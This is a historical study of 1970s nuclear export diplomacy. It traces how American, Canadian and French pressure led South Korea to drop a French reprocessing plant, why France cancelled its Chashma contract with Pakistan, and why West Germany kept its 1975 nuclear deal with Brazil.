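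Sneider's new instructions combined threats with offers. If South Korea went ahead with the purchase, the administration would withdraw its request to Congress for $249 million in credits for Kori-2. The administration would also continue to forbid the reprocessing of American-derived fuel, and future nuclear cooperation could suffer. If South Korea cancelled, the United States would help it make low-enriched reactor fuel, train its scientists, provide enrichment and reprocessing services, and support its participation in a regional plant.

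The threat about credits was believable because Congress would probably have refused them anyway, but it also put American reactor sales at risk. Export-Import Bank loans had helped sell American reactors in South Korea since the late 1960s, when diplomats and Westinghouse lobbied the reluctant bank to finance one (Multinational Monitor, 1982). French companies were now discussing selling two reactors to Seoul, and Habib and Lord feared that these could replace later American orders and perhaps Kori-2 itself.

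The warning about wider ties was vaguer. Habib and Lord said that the approach involved no threats to the political and security relationship, no breach of existing fuel contracts and no end to private nuclear trade. Yet the talking points included a warning that an independent ability to separate plutonium "could seriously affect our political and security relationships". The South Korean government depended on American troops and may have heard this as a threat.

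Sneider took the message to the prime minister on 8 December. The next day, after a meeting with Park, Assistant Secretary Philip Habib repeated it to Park's secretary-general, according to an embassy cable, *ROK Nuclear Reprocessing* (State Department, 1975). A South Korean vice minister soon asked exactly what nuclear help the United States would provide. In another cable, on 19 December, the State Department told Sneider not to go into detail until Seoul had decided to cancel the plant, because the South Koreans might use the talks to get more and more commitments while only postponing it. The department would still allow Park a face-saving concession if he needed one.

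### Canada's condition

Canada was selling South Korea a CANDU reactor, which runs on natural uranium. Used fuel is easier to divert from a CANDU than from a light-water reactor. After India's test, Canada declined to supply a research reactor that South Korea also wanted, and it made the CANDU sale conditional on Seoul ratifying the NPT. The National Assembly ratified the treaty in March 1975, according to The Korea Times (2008).

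Canada gradually tied its reactor sale to the French plant. In July the Canadian ambassador, under pressure from his parliament, told Sneider that the sale could fall through if Seoul did not explain the plant adequately. Choi and Lee write that Canada insisted that Seoul cancel the plant and delayed signing the nuclear cooperation agreement that the reactor sale required. But in November Habib and Lord noted that Canada had not yet asked directly for cancellation. Lord and Miller's talking points of 4 December proposed that Canada do so and consider using reactor sales or credits as leverage.

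By January the South Koreans were taking the risk seriously. The deadline for signing the Canadian agreement was 26 January. On the 14th Deputy Prime Minister Nam told Sneider that his government had come a "long way" toward giving up the French plant, but might not be able to cancel in time because an American delegation would not arrive until the 22nd. He warned that Park's office would blame Washington if Canada failed to sign. In a cable that the State Department (1976) forwarded to Ottawa, Sneider reported replying that Canada made its own decisions and competed with the United States for reactor sales. He did not mention that Washington had planned to ask Canada for this kind of help.

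Canada had its own reasons, since its government feared the reaction in parliament if it signed the CANDU agreement while the Americans withheld the Kori-2 loan. The two rivals made each other's threats more effective, because South Korea could not replace an American reactor with a Canadian one and keep the French plant. Seoul gave way and signed the CANDU agreement on 26 January. The Korea Times describes the formal step as an indefinite postponement of the plant, which was easier for Park to accept than an open reversal.

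### What France said and did

In June 1975, Bertrand Goldschmidt, France's representative on the IAEA's board, had told American officials that "there wasn't much money in reprocessing sales". He said France would not object to a South Korean withdrawal if somebody reimbursed Saint-Gobain for its termination costs.

Washington couldn't find a way to pay the $4 million. Lodal and Elliott thought Congress would see a direct payment as "buying them off", and they ruled out compensating South Korea through economic or military aid. The remaining options were to make the South Koreans bear the cost, or to ignore the French demand and risk losing French cooperation in the suppliers' talks. Choi and Lee, who follow the case to its end, mention no payment, so it is unclear whether the firm got its money back. The sum was in any case less than 2 percent of the Kori-2 credits.

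President Giscard d'Estaing had political reasons to want South Korea to withdraw. He wanted closer relations with Washington, including American help with missiles and an advanced computer. But the CEA and Prime Minister Jacques Chirac favored nuclear exports, and cancelling an international contract under American pressure would have angered their supporters. Choi and Lee found that Giscard delayed his decision and asked Ford to get South Korea to cancel instead.

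France also had a commercial reason not to be the one to cancel the plant. Doing so might have offended South Korea, which was considering French reactors worth far more than the plant. American officials knew this and repeatedly assured France that they did not want to exclude it from the rest of the South Korean market. *Foreign nuclear sales continue*, an article from about the time of the cancellation, reported that France still planned to sell South Korea two power reactors.

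France therefore formally kept its word, but it also held up the sale. At a meeting in Japan from 10 to 12 December 1975, Saint-Gobain told a South Korean official that Giscard was withholding approval because he doubted that the plant was only for peaceful use. South Korea offered further assurances but still did not get approval.

Choi and Lee conclude that Seoul gave up when it realized that France would not deliver. A CIA report described in the Nautilus Institute's *Park Chung Hee, the CIA, and the Bomb* attributes the decision to Park's wish to avoid friction with the United States, and dates the suspension of the weapons program itself to December 1976. The timing doesn't show which explanation is right, because the news from Saint-Gobain came within days of Sneider's and Habib's warnings in Seoul. South Korea had resisted American pressure through the autumn, while the French sale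 was still moving forward. In December it faced losing the plant, the American credits and the Canadian reactor all at once.

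## Why did France give up its contract with Pakistan?

France hoped that Pakistan would cancel its order for a reprocessing plant, as South Korea had done in January 1976, but Pakistan refused. President Giscard d'Estaing defended the contract on American television in 1976. Over the next two years, he took charge of nuclear exports, and Pakistan rejected a new design that would have made the plant less useful for making bombs. He withdrew from the contract in 1978.

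### The Chashma contract

Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto secretly decided to seek nuclear weapons after Pakistan lost the 1971 war with India. According to the National Security Archive's *The United States and Pakistan's Quest for the Bomb* (2010), he opened negotiations for a French reprocessing plant in 1973. In late 1974, Saint-Gobain Techniques Nouvelles, the French company that later signed the South Korean contract too, reached a deal with Pakistan's atomic energy commission for a plant at Chashma, in Punjab. The two governments did not sign their own agreement until 17 March 1976. Until then, France could have held up the sale by withholding approval, as it had just done with the South Korean plant.

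The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that Munir Ahmad Khan, the country's atomic energy chief, told reporters in March 1975 that Pakistan might have 24 nuclear power stations by the end of the 1990s. An American estimate held that a reprocessing plant had to serve at least 25,000 megawatts to be economic, so even 24 stations would have had to average more than 1,000 megawatts each to justify one.

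In 1976 Pakistan had one power reactor, a small Canadian CANDU at Karachi. A CIA study of April 1978 described the French plant as the right size to reprocess that reactor's fuel if Pakistan ran the reactor to make as much weapons-grade plutonium as possible. That would mean removing fuel early, which leaves far more used fuel to reprocess than normal operation does. *Demarche to Pakistan on Nuclear Fuel Reprocessing* (Atherton, 1976), a State Department memo, called the French plant a pilot plant, while a Pakistani account quoted in *Pakistan's Chashma reprocessing plant may be completed* (International Panel on Fissile Materials, 2015) called it commercial-scale.

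The safeguards agreement that France, Pakistan and the IAEA signed on 18 March 1976 does not state the plant's price or capacity. It was strict by the standards of the time. In the IAEA's *The Text of the Safeguards Agreement of 18 March 1976* (1976), Pakistan promised not to use the plant, or any plutonium from it, for weapons, other military purposes or any explosive device. Like the London guidelines, the agreement treated any similar plant that Pakistan built within an agreed period as a copy, open to inspection. If the agreement lapsed, building a copy would bring the agreement back into force.

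But Pakistan had not joined the NPT, and the agreement covered only part of its nuclear program. The agreement also allowed Pakistan to separate plutonium and store it under inspection.

### France defends the sale

Shortly before the signing, Kissinger wrote to Sauvagnargues, the French foreign minister, asking him to help persuade Pakistan to cancel the plant, or at least to delay the sale. In the letter, which is in the State Department's *Telegram 59655 From the Department of State to the Embassy in France*, he argued that Pakistan wanted a much larger plutonium capacity than South Korea had and did not need it economically. He wrote that Pakistan might use it to match India's bomb, or to win concessions for not doing so. He added that a government could break or renounce even the best safeguards agreement.

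Sauvagnargues refused on 16 March. He argued that the sale fitted the London principles and pointed out that Washington had had almost a year to raise the matter with Pakistan. He called the American "campaign against our nuclear exports" tendentious. France and Pakistan signed the next day.

Bhutto defended the plant in a letter to President Ford at the end of the month. He described the safeguards as "iron-clad" and the nuclear program as almost two decades old, according to the archive's summary of *Letter from Bhutto to Ford, 30 March 1976* (2023). Giscard visited Washington in May but reached no agreement with Ford on the issue. He then told NBC that the sale carried "all possible guarantees" against military use, according to a news report that Dawn (2026) reprinted.

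In private Giscard was more flexible. By September 1975 his government had told the Americans that it would not cancel the contract itself but would not oppose their efforts to persuade Pakistan to cancel. According to Sarkar, Giscard wanted Pakistan to cancel so that French industry could not demand compensation from the French government and his Gaullist rivals could not accuse him of giving in to Washington. The Gaullists' leader, Jacques Chirac, was Giscard's own prime minister. In August 1976 Chirac publicly refused to discuss the contract with the Americans, citing national sovereignty.

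### American pressure on Pakistan

American officials had planned to object before the IAEA's board considered the safeguards agreement in February 1976 and before Kissinger's dinner with Bhutto in New York on the 26th. The board approved the agreement on the 24th. Ford then asked Bhutto to give up the plant, but Bhutto refused.

In July the State Department proposed linking the plant to military aid. Under the plan described in *Kissinger's Interim Decisions Regarding Pakistan's Nuclear Acquisition* (Elliott and Oakley, 1976), Washington would tell Bhutto that it would not consider any military aid, especially A-7 attack aircraft, until Pakistan cancelled the plant. It would also ask the Shah of Iran to offer Pakistan a share in a future multinational reprocessing plant.

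Kissinger went to Pakistan in August and offered 110 A-7s if Pakistan cancelled the contract. He also warned Bhutto that Congress could cut off aid and that Jimmy Carter, who was attacking Kissinger's record on proliferation in the presidential campaign, would be tougher if he won. Bhutto turned him down. Indian diplomats in Washington thought the publicity had made a compromise harder, since giving up the plant would now look like "abject surrender".

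The threat to cut off aid rested on the Symington amendment, which Congress had passed on 30 June 1976. Sarkar describes it as a ban on economic and military aid to any country that exported or imported enrichment or reprocessing technology without full-scope safeguards. The Glenn amendment of August 1977 then split the ban into two sections, one for enrichment and one for reprocessing. The National Security Archive interprets the Symington amendment as covering only enrichment, and thinks that officials who applied it to the French reprocessing plant in June 1977 were confused. On Sarkar's account, they were citing the right law, because the Symington amendment still covered reprocessing at that time.

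Those officials were worried because the press had reported that France was sending Pakistan blueprints. They argued that the law did not apply while Washington was still trying to stop the purchase. Warren Christopher, the deputy secretary of state, doubted that Congress would accept this argument. In September the administration cut off development aid to Pakistan without announcing it.

Carter had also considered offering Pakistan incentives to give up the plant. In April 1977 Christopher proposed offering Bhutto F-5E fighters, economic aid, guaranteed reactor fuel and financing for a French power reactor. The reactor sale would have given French industry some compensation for losing the plant contract. Carter questioned most of the package, including American financing for a French sale, and in July the army overthrew Bhutto.

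These measures were weaker than the ones that had worked on South Korea. Pakistan had no American troops to lose, and the aid was modest. When Washington was ready to resume aid in October 1978, officials could approve $37 million in development agreements and $40 million for food, with another $40 million under consideration. South Korea had stood to lose $249 million in credits for a single reactor. American pressure therefore did not make Pakistan cancel the contract, and France had to decide whether to cancel it.

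### Giscard takes control of nuclear exports

Chirac resigned in late August 1976. Giscard replaced him with Raymond Barre, who was loyal to the president, and appointed a new foreign minister, Louis de Guiringaud, who was more committed to nonproliferation than Sauvagnargues. In September Giscard created a Council on Foreign Nuclear Policy, which he chaired. *La France et la non-prolifération nucléaire* (Soutou 2011) lists the council's members as the prime minister, the ministers of foreign affairs, defence, industry, economy and foreign trade, the head of the CEA and the president's chief of staff.

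The council had to approve the CEA's dealings abroad, including the technology it promised and the loans that went with it. Before the council existed, the CEA had run nuclear exports almost alone. The foreign ministry was more cautious, and the council guaranteed that the ministry's views reached the president.

In October the council rejected an Iranian request for a plant like Pakistan's. The Iranians were furious at being treated differently. Soutou suggests that the French government may have thought an Iranian bomb would be more destabilizing than a Pakistani one, especially for France's partners in the Middle East.

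De Guiringaud told Ford and Kissinger on 1 October that France wanted its new policy to appear "independent even though it is coordinated with you". He also asked for advance notice of American statements so that France could make its own first.

At its third meeting, in December, the council announced that France would sell no more reprocessing plants abroad. The decision would apparently not affect Pakistan's contract, according to *French nuclear decision* (1976), a report in the New Zealand newspaper The Press. France also promised fuel to every country that bought French reactors, so that none would need its own enrichment or reprocessing plant.

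Keeping the Pakistan contract was consistent with the exemption for signed contracts that France had insisted on in the London talks. It also postponed paying compensation, which a ban on future sales did not require. A British report from early 1977, summarized in *Pages 56-59 from FCO 66927* (2023), stated that the French had privately indicated they were now willing to cancel, but that Pakistan was unlikely to agree before its election on 7 March. Canada had already cut off nuclear exports and technical aid to Pakistan, and work at Chashma was continuing.

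### The proposal to change the design

France next proposed changing the plant to use co-processing, which would keep the plutonium mixed with uranium instead of separating it. The mixture could still be used in reactor fuel but not directly in a bomb. A government could separate the plutonium later, but it would need more equipment and time.

The proposal was also a test of Pakistan's intentions, because accepting the mixture would cause little loss to a buyer interested only in fuel but would remove the plant's main attraction for one that wanted weapons. General Muhammad Zia-ul-Haq, who had replaced Bhutto, rejected the proposal. According to an account quoted by the National Security Archive, the French then became "convinced Pakistan wanted the atomic bomb" and made a final decision to back out.

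Zia's refusal suggested that he wanted a bomb, but did not prove it. Pakistan had signed a contract for a conventional plant and accepted inspections, and any buyer might resent having to take a different plant, especially under foreign pressure. American officials later asked Pakistan to promise not to build a reprocessing plant of its own. The foreign minister, Agha Shahi, replied that no country would accept such a demand and that Pakistan would keep "all its options".

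Accounts differ slightly on when France decided to give up the contract. By October 1977 the American ambassador in Islamabad, Arthur Hummel, was reporting that the French were looking for a way out of it. Soutou found that Giscard told Carter of the decision on 6 January 1978, which suggests that Giscard had made it by the end of 1977. The National Security Archive dates the decision to early 1978 and reports that Washington learned of it at the end of May. Giscard may have given Carter only a general assurance in January, while still hoping that Pakistan would accept the new design.

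By then France had apparently handed over the plans. The cancellation denied Pakistan the equipment and French help with the sensitive parts of the plant, but Pakistan kept what it had already learned.

### Why the decision changed

Kissinger had set out the case against the plant in March 1976, including Pakistan's rivalry with India and its lack of economic need, and France had signed anyway. New evidence about Pakistan's aims therefore does not explain the reversal on its own. By 1978, the French government was also looking for reasons to withdraw, and Pakistan had given it one by rejecting a French proposal. Giscard had told his staff that he was "indignant" at the export policy of André Giraud, the head of the CEA.

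French officials had also begun to see proliferation as a threat to France's position. Many Gaullists had believed that more nuclear powers would weaken the two superpowers and give France more freedom. From 1976, Soutou writes, French elites began to accept that proliferation would instead leave the superpowers dominant and reduce the influence of medium-sized nuclear powers like France. This argument appealed to people who cared about national status as well as those who worried about war in South Asia.

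The contest between the CEA and the foreign ministry explains the timing best. Within four months of Chirac's departure, France had a new council, had turned down Iran and had stopped offering reprocessing plants. The CEA could no longer make policy by itself, but it kept some influence because diplomats often had to ask its experts whether an export was dangerous, even though the CEA wanted to sell it. One CEA expert told the foreign ministry that anyone could do reprocessing. According to a book review in La Vie des idées (2016), the political scientist Florent Pouponneau sees nuclear restraint as a "game within the game", one part of wider political and bureaucratic struggles.

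The United States gave France several reasons to cooperate. Sarkar documents a series of bargains in which Ford allowed French reactor sales to the Soviet Union and stopped requiring separate American approval for exports of French reactors based on Westinghouse designs. In May 1976 Kissinger also recommended letting an American company sell France a CYBER 76 supercomputer for its nuclear weapons program, arguing that this could make France more cooperative on exports of sensitive plants.

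The bargains did not directly lead France to cancel the Pakistani contract, since Giscard defended the sale on television in the same month that Kissinger made his recommendation. The bargains may have made cooperation more attractive over time, and by 1978 Giscard had his own reasons to avoid a quarrel with Carter. But he did not simply follow American wishes. France went ahead with its 1976 agreement to sell Iraq a research reactor that used uranium enriched to 93 percent, which was suitable for bombs. That sale is hard to reconcile with a general French conversion to nonproliferation.

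### The business of reprocessing in France

France also had a commercial reason to stop exporting reprocessing plants, because it was starting to sell reprocessing as a service to foreign utilities, which could send their used fuel to La Hague, in Normandy. Global Chance, a French group of energy experts, notes that France began large-scale commercial reprocessing there as the sale to Pakistan was being blocked. West German utilities were among the customers. A country with its own plant would have less need for La Hague, so the ban on plant exports and the fuel guarantee of December 1976 both suited the French industry.

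In early 1978 French officials considered going further by requiring buyers of French reactors to send their used fuel to France. France would store the plutonium and return it only as the buyers' civilian programs needed it. This would have reduced the risk of diversion and brought France more business.

France may well have earned more from reprocessing services than from selling reprocessing plants, since Bertrand Goldschmidt of the CEA had told the Americans in 1975 that there was little money in selling plants. But Soutou does not put a value on the service contracts, so the comparison rests on remarks like Goldschmidt's. The commercial motive also explains the general ban better than the Pakistani cancellation, because Pakistan had one small reactor and would not have been an important customer for La Hague.

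Protecting France's reprocessing plant at La Hague from Carter probably mattered more. Carter wanted a worldwide halt to reprocessing, which would have ended France's plan to control every stage of its own nuclear fuel. French officials suspected the American preoccupation with plutonium was an excuse to block France's reprocessing business, especially since they thought enriching uranium with centrifuges was a faster route to a bomb. Giving up one doubtful export may have made it easier for France to defend reprocessing at home, though no French document shows Giscard making that trade. Soutou was refused access to the presidential files on nuclear policy.

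### A cancellation without an announcement

France told Zia of its decision in the summer of 1978, and Zia asked Giscard to reconsider. In a letter on 9 August, Giscard suggested that Pakistan study "common measures" to bring the contract into line with nonproliferation as France defined it. He also raised the possibility of returning to the matter after the international fuel-cycle study that Carter had started. Hummel, who heard the French ambassador read the letter aloud, found it full of "pious sentiments". The Pakistanis understood that the deal was over and announced the cancellation themselves on 23 August.

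Washington wanted clearer confirmation because Congress would ask for proof before restoring aid. The State Department's *Next Steps on Pakistan Reprocessing Deal* (1978) asked for an official assurance that the deal was off and that France had transferred no equipment, material or technology since the Glenn amendment took effect on 4 August 1977.

André Jacomet, the French foreign ministry's adviser on nonproliferation, declined to confirm publicly that France had given up the contract. He told the American negotiator Gerard Smith in September 1978 that the decision was final, but that Chirac and the Gaullists would probably make an issue of it if France announced it. The State Department's *Smith-Jacomet Meeting* (1978) records his suggestion that the Americans quote Zia's statements instead. He worried that even a confidential assurance to Congress would sooner or later appear in the American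 press. A week later, Jacomet hinted that France might reconsider its refusal if the Americans took their request to the foreign minister or the ministry's secretary general, according to the State Department's *Update on French Pakistani Reprocessing Situation* (1978).

American officials had similar concerns about Giscard's position. Dawn's *US lobbied to stop Pakistan nuclear drive* reports from declassified documents that Christopher urged a "low profile" because any sign of yielding to American pressure would "severely embarrass" Giscard. China favored the plant as a way to strengthen Pakistan, and the French were annoyed when Hummel told the Chinese ambassador about the decision before France had informed Beijing.

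France also wanted to keep Pakistan as a customer and avoid offending other Muslim countries, where it hoped to sell nuclear equipment to help pay for oil. Two French technicians stayed at Chashma into November. They worked on the building, not the sensitive equipment, and one kept the French government informed about the site. Jacomet had explained that withdrawing them at once would attract attention. The State Department's *Pakistan Reprocessing Plant* (1978) also shows that he agreed to discuss plutonium storage with Pakistan only to keep talks going, although France hoped there would be no plutonium to store. When Agha Shahi met Giscard that month, they also discussed French missiles and Mirage aircraft.

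The quiet approach meant that American officials had to reassure Congress without a French statement, while a French magazine reported that a firm had received a licence to export more equipment for the plant. Jacomet denied the report. A member of Giscard's staff said that Pakistan was determined to finish the plant and was looking for another supplier, according to the State Department's *Elysée Views on Reprocessing Issues* (1978). China had assured the Americans that it would not help, and they found the assurance credible.

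### The settlement with Pakistan

France and Pakistan argued over compensation for more than a decade. They settled when Prime Minister Nawaz Sharif visited Paris, probably in January 1992, since MEED's *Pakistan France wins submarine contract* reports a visit by him that month. According to the archive's summary of a British diplomatic file, *Pages 238-240 from FCO 177-540*, France would give Pakistan 650 million francs in credits for buying French goods, as compensation for Pakistan's investment in infrastructure.

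That was about $120 million at the exchange rate of the time. French prices had more than doubled since France cancelled the contract in 1978, so the settlement was worth less than 325 million in 1978 francs. The credits also cost France less than cash would have, because French companies received the orders, although Pakistan might have bought some of the goods anyway.

The settlement covered Pakistan's spending, so it does not measure the revenue or profit Saint-Gobain lost. France also offered Pakistan help with electricity. President François Mitterrand had made a political commitment in 1990 to supply a power reactor, but France later refused to discuss it unless Pakistan joined the NPT and accepted full-scope safeguards. It agreed to provide hydroelectric and oil-fired power stations instead. Another summary, *Pages 256-257 from FCO 177-540*, describes the settlement and the power stations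 together as the price France paid to get out of the affair. But the power stations were also business for French companies, so their full value should not count as a loss.

Giscard had wanted Pakistan to cancel partly to avoid owing compensation to French industry. Because France withdrew instead, a later government had to settle with Pakistan. But France did not lose the Pakistani market. During the same visit, the two countries agreed on the sale of three minesweepers for 1,300 million francs, twice the settlement. They also began talks on a submarine order, which France later won.

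## Why did West Germany keep its deal with Brazil?

West Germany kept its 1975 nuclear contract with Brazil despite two years of American objections, and gave up only sales it had not yet signed. The contract included a reprocessing plant and enrichment technology for a country that refused to join the NPT. Most of the money was in the reactors, but the German government feared Brazil would not buy them without the sensitive plants.

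### Why Brazil left Westinghouse

In 1971, Brazil chose Westinghouse to build its first power reactor, Angra 1. It also asked for help with enrichment and reprocessing, which the United States left out of the sale. Brazil's military rulers wanted to make their own nuclear fuel for energy and national prestige. Patti and Spektor (2020) add in *We Are Not a Nonproliferation Agency* that since 1967 the rulers had deliberately kept open the option of building a nuclear explosive.

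Brazil imported almost all its oil, so the price rise of 1973 made nuclear power look urgent. The government planned eight nuclear plants and in February 1974 began looking for partners in Europe. French negotiators offered reactors, with fuel from a European consortium, but no enrichment technology. The Germans were willing to discuss every stage of the fuel cycle.

That summer, only two months after Brazil had signed its contracts, the United States notified it that their fuel supply was no longer firmly guaranteed. The contracts allowed for this, but the Brazilian government took great offense and complained that the United States had not suspended similar contracts with Israel and Egypt. The United States had given the notice because it was short of enrichment capacity. The State Department's top science official later admitted to Congress, in testimony that Gall quotes, "We saw that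 coming. We did not take action".

The Germans and Brazilians began negotiating a major agreement in mid-February, about half a year before the notice. Gall dates the intensive German negotiations to the months after the notice, which supports Westinghouse's complaint about its lost order. But the notice probably strengthened a decision that Brazil was already close to making.

American firms tried to win the business back. In early 1975 Westinghouse and the engineering company Bechtel each offered Brazil a new package, and Bechtel's included an enrichment plant. The State Department said it would not permit such a transfer, particularly to a country outside the NPT. Westinghouse might therefore have lost the order even with guaranteed fuel, because American export policy barred it from selling what Brazil most wanted.

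Bechtel's offer also embarrassed American diplomats. According to Gall, four State Department officials went to Bonn, the West German capital, in April 1975 to argue that enrichment technology was too dangerous to sell to Brazil. When they got home, they learned that Bechtel had offered Brazil the same kind of technology two weeks earlier.

### The contract of June 1975

The two governments signed their agreement on 27 June 1975, eight weeks after West Germany ratified the NPT. Brazil would buy two reactors from Kraftwerk Union and planned to buy six more by 1990. It would also get a pilot reprocessing plant, enrichment technology and training. Joint companies would handle everything from uranium prospecting to reactor components. The whole program was worth about 12 billion marks, or roughly $5 billion, the largest export deal in West German history.

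Kraftwerk Union badly needed the orders. A German official estimated that the home market provided only 40 percent of the nuclear industry's business, according to *Roots of Animosity* (Hilfrich, 2014), a study based mainly on German archives. In *The FRG-Brazil Nuclear Sale*, a 1977 memorandum for the White House, the CIA calculated that Brazil's eight reactors made up half of all the foreign orders the industry had ever received.

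West Germany stood to gain less than the full 12 billion marks. Only the first two reactors were firm orders, and German banks were lending Brazil $1 billion at favorable rates to pay for them. Gall writes that Bonn had taken on all the financial risk.

The enrichment technology was an experimental process called the jet nozzle. A stream of uranium gas, mixed with a much lighter gas, shoots along a tightly curved wall. The heavier uranium-238 molecules concentrate toward the outside of the curve, and a sharp edge splits the stream in two, with slightly more uranium-235 in one part than the other. Because the difference is so small, a plant needs many stages and a great deal of electricity. The process had reached only the pilot stage in Germany, and Brazil would help pay to develop it to industrial scale.

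Brazil had wanted centrifuges, but West Germany refused to export them. Bandarra (2021), in *From Bonn with love*, attributes the refusal mainly to Britain and the Netherlands, which shared the technology with West Germany in the enrichment consortium Urenco and could veto its export. Patti and Spektor put more weight on American pressure. They also found that Bonn waited months to tell the Brazilians about its decision, perhaps because it feared losing the whole deal.

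Peter Hermes, who led the negotiations for the German foreign office, considered the jet nozzle process safer because it was inefficient. Inefficiency was a weak safeguard, since South Africa, which had worked with German researchers on the process, later adapted it to make weapons-grade uranium. In Brazil, the process proved impractical even for reactor fuel, according to the Wilson Center's *US Diplomatic Efforts Stalled Brazil's Nuclear Program in 1970s*.

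### The three-way safeguards agreement

In February 1976 the IAEA's board approved a safeguards agreement between the agency, West Germany and Brazil. It covered the plants and materials West Germany supplied, and any other plants Brazil built with German know-how. Brazil promised not to use any of them for a nuclear explosive. Patti and Spektor describe it as the first agreement to put safeguards on enrichment in a country outside the NPT.

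The agreement did not cover plants that Brazil developed by itself. When the contract came out, a semi-official commentary in the Brazilian press pointed out this gap and suggested that Brazil might still develop nuclear devices with its own technology, "based on knowledge acquired by Brazilian technicians" who had worked with the jet nozzle.

The State Department and the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency opposed approving the safeguards agreement, while the American envoy to the IAEA favored it. Kissinger settled the dispute when he went to Brazil that month and promised American support "without reservations". According to Patti and Spektor, France voted against the agreement only weeks before it signed its own contract with Pakistan.

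### Mixed signals under Ford

The Ford administration objected to the sale before the Germans had signed anything. In March 1975 it asked Bonn to delay any agreement on enrichment or reprocessing plants until the suppliers had agreed on common policies. *Telegram 66020 From the Department of State* records the reply that the German ambassador, Berndt von Staden, delivered on 21 March. Bonn said it saw little prospect of a common policy and would wait no longer, given "the legitimate interests of our nuclear industry".

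Fred Iklé, the head of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, told von Staden that the IAEA had too few inspectors and that reprocessing plants would be especially hard to inspect. He also questioned why Brazil needed one, since the United States had more than fifty reactors and no reprocessing plant in operation. Washington was refusing to let Iran, a party to the NPT, store plutonium from American fuel, and he worried that this would be harder to defend if Brazil could store plutonium without its supplier's oversight.

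Hermes was unmoved. He wrote to von Staden that if West Germany gave in, it might lose the deal without helping nonproliferation, and that the Americans might "ultimately step in" themselves.

Kissinger undercut his own officials. When the American press attacked the sale in June 1975, he complained to his staff, "We are not a nonproliferation agency," and later apologized to the Brazilians. He thought Brazil and West Germany had acted in good faith, and he wanted Brazil as a regional ally. President Ford avoided the subject when the German president and foreign minister visited Washington that month, less than two weeks before the signing.

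Kissinger became more worried in 1976, when West Germany was planning to sell reprocessing technology to Iran as well. In May he told the German foreign minister, Hans-Dietrich Genscher, "Maybe we shouldn't sell any." Hilfrich compared the American and German records of their meeting and found that the German note taker had turned Kissinger's own concern into a warning about Congress. But Kissinger often blamed Congress, which made that reading easy, and he later called the Brazilian and Iranian deals "quite reasonable".

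The concerns that American officials raised quietly helped keep centrifuges out of the deal and led Bonn to negotiate the three-way safeguards agreement. But the administration never made a serious threat. Kissinger's adviser Helmut Sonnenfeldt said in March 1976 that cutting off the allies' nuclear fuel "would mean the death knell for NATO".

### The secret talks with Brazil

After Ford lost the November 1976 election, his officials offered Brazil guaranteed fuel and economic help if it would postpone the sensitive plants. Brazil replied that it could not cancel them outright but might accept some kind of moratorium. In late December Seymour Rubin, an American lawyer whom both Ford and Carter trusted, flew secretly to Brasília and received an encouraging answer from President Ernesto Geisel's chief of staff.

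Carter had meanwhile made the sale a campaign issue, demanding a halt to German and French deliveries even under signed contracts. After he took office, his nonproliferation official, Joseph Nye, told the press that Washington was negotiating to stop the transfers to Brazil. Vice President Walter Mondale then raised the matter in Bonn without involving the Brazilians. Finally, the State Department issued a press release claiming that Brazil had agreed to renegotiate. Brazil broke off the secret talks in mid-February 1977, within a month of Carter's inauguration.

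Patti and Spektor's evidence shows that a deal was possible, but not that it was close, so it does not establish that discretion would have succeeded. They found no documents on a January meeting between Geisel and Deputy Secretary of State Charles Robinson, and relied on Robinson's recollection. The American officials who reported progress with Brazil also believed that Pakistan's prime minister had agreed to postpone the French plant indefinitely, yet Pakistan kept that contract.

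Brazil's foreign minister, Antônio Azeredo da Silveira, learned of Rubin's mission only in January 1977 and opposed the bargain on principle. Silveira (1977), in *Memorandum from Brazilian Foreign Minister Silveira to President Geisel*, argued that Brazil would make huge investments in reactors "only to find itself" permanently dependent on foreign fuel. He also argued that nobody could know what conditions the United States might later attach to its supplies, a concern that was hard to answer after the notice of 1974.

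### The crisis of 1977

In November 1976, Vice President-elect Mondale privately asked Chancellor Helmut Schmidt not to carry out the agreement before Carter's inauguration. Schmidt at first agreed to wait, and acknowledged that "political considerations" might force his government to relent. The next step was to send Brazil the blueprints for the sensitive plants, so whether Bonn sent them would show whether it was going ahead.

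Mondale visited Bonn in late January. Schmidt had asked for confidentiality, but newspapers soon reported that Mondale had persuaded him to look for ways to change the contract. Secretary of State Cyrus Vance also said publicly that Washington wanted to make the enrichment and reprocessing plants unnecessary. Schmidt was angry because any concession would now look like obedience to Washington.

Talks in Washington in February went badly. Hermes, who represented West Germany, had no mandate to renegotiate and refused even to discuss the contract. The Americans again proposed to supply Brazil with guaranteed fuel. Hermes replied that recent American deliveries had been unreliable and that the offer would compete with uranium Urenco was going to sell to Brazil. When Warren Christopher of the State Department said that Brazil could use civilian technology to build a bomb, Hermes snapped, "India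 was supplied by others." This was true, but India's case supported Christopher's point. Christopher warned of "highly unwelcome consequences" if Bonn sent the blueprints without further consultation.

By March Brazil was protesting about the delay, and German industry and newspapers were criticizing American interference. Carter was preparing a statement on nuclear policy and gave the Germans 72 hours to comment on it. Schmidt took this as an ultimatum. On 31 March he told Vance that Carter had promised him a range of alternatives, none of which had arrived. He said that West Germany could not make its treaties depend on "the consent of third parties" and that he would lose face before parliament and industry if he gave way.

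Schmidt approved the release of the blueprints and specified that they go to Brazil before Carter spoke. On 7 April his government issued a declaration that favored safeguards over bans on technology. Carter's statement later that day was milder than the Germans had feared. He said he was not trying to impose his will on countries such as West Germany, and he proposed an international study of the fuel cycle.

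The United States could have put more pressure on West Germany, which depended on American troops and bought much of its reactor fuel from the United States. The CIA thought that Bonn would probably give in only under "the most intense US pressure". Washington had been holding up uranium deliveries to Europe, but that April an American official told the European Commission that the embargo would end within six weeks. West Germany received only a warning of unspecified consequences, whereas South Korea had faced the loss of a specific loan.

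The CIA expected Brazil to resist as well. It thought Brazil's leaders would almost certainly reject incentives or minor sanctions. The economy was vulnerable to major sanctions, but the agency feared that these might split the armed forces and make the country unstable.

### The renunciation that spared Brazil

In mid-June 1977 West Germany announced that it would export no more reprocessing plants or technology. Schmidt told Carter that existing contracts were exempt. The government then quietly dropped a similar deal that it had been negotiating with Iran in parallel with the Brazilian one.

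Schmidt had earlier defended the Iranian plan with some force. In July 1975 Günter van Well, the head of the foreign office's political section, advised against it and recommended a pause in sensitive exports. But when Schmidt visited the Shah that November, he promised that only West Germany's interests, not the suppliers' talks in London, would guide its policy. This went well beyond what the foreign office had prepared.

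Hilfrich notes that some historians credit the renunciation more to French than to American pressure. France wanted West Germany to match its own halt of the previous December. A senior French diplomat had suggested that Bonn simply stop making such sales and drop its talk of equal rights to technology, because that talk sounded like an announcement of more sales. This allowed Schmidt to move toward his European partners without breaking a contract or appearing to surrender to Carter.

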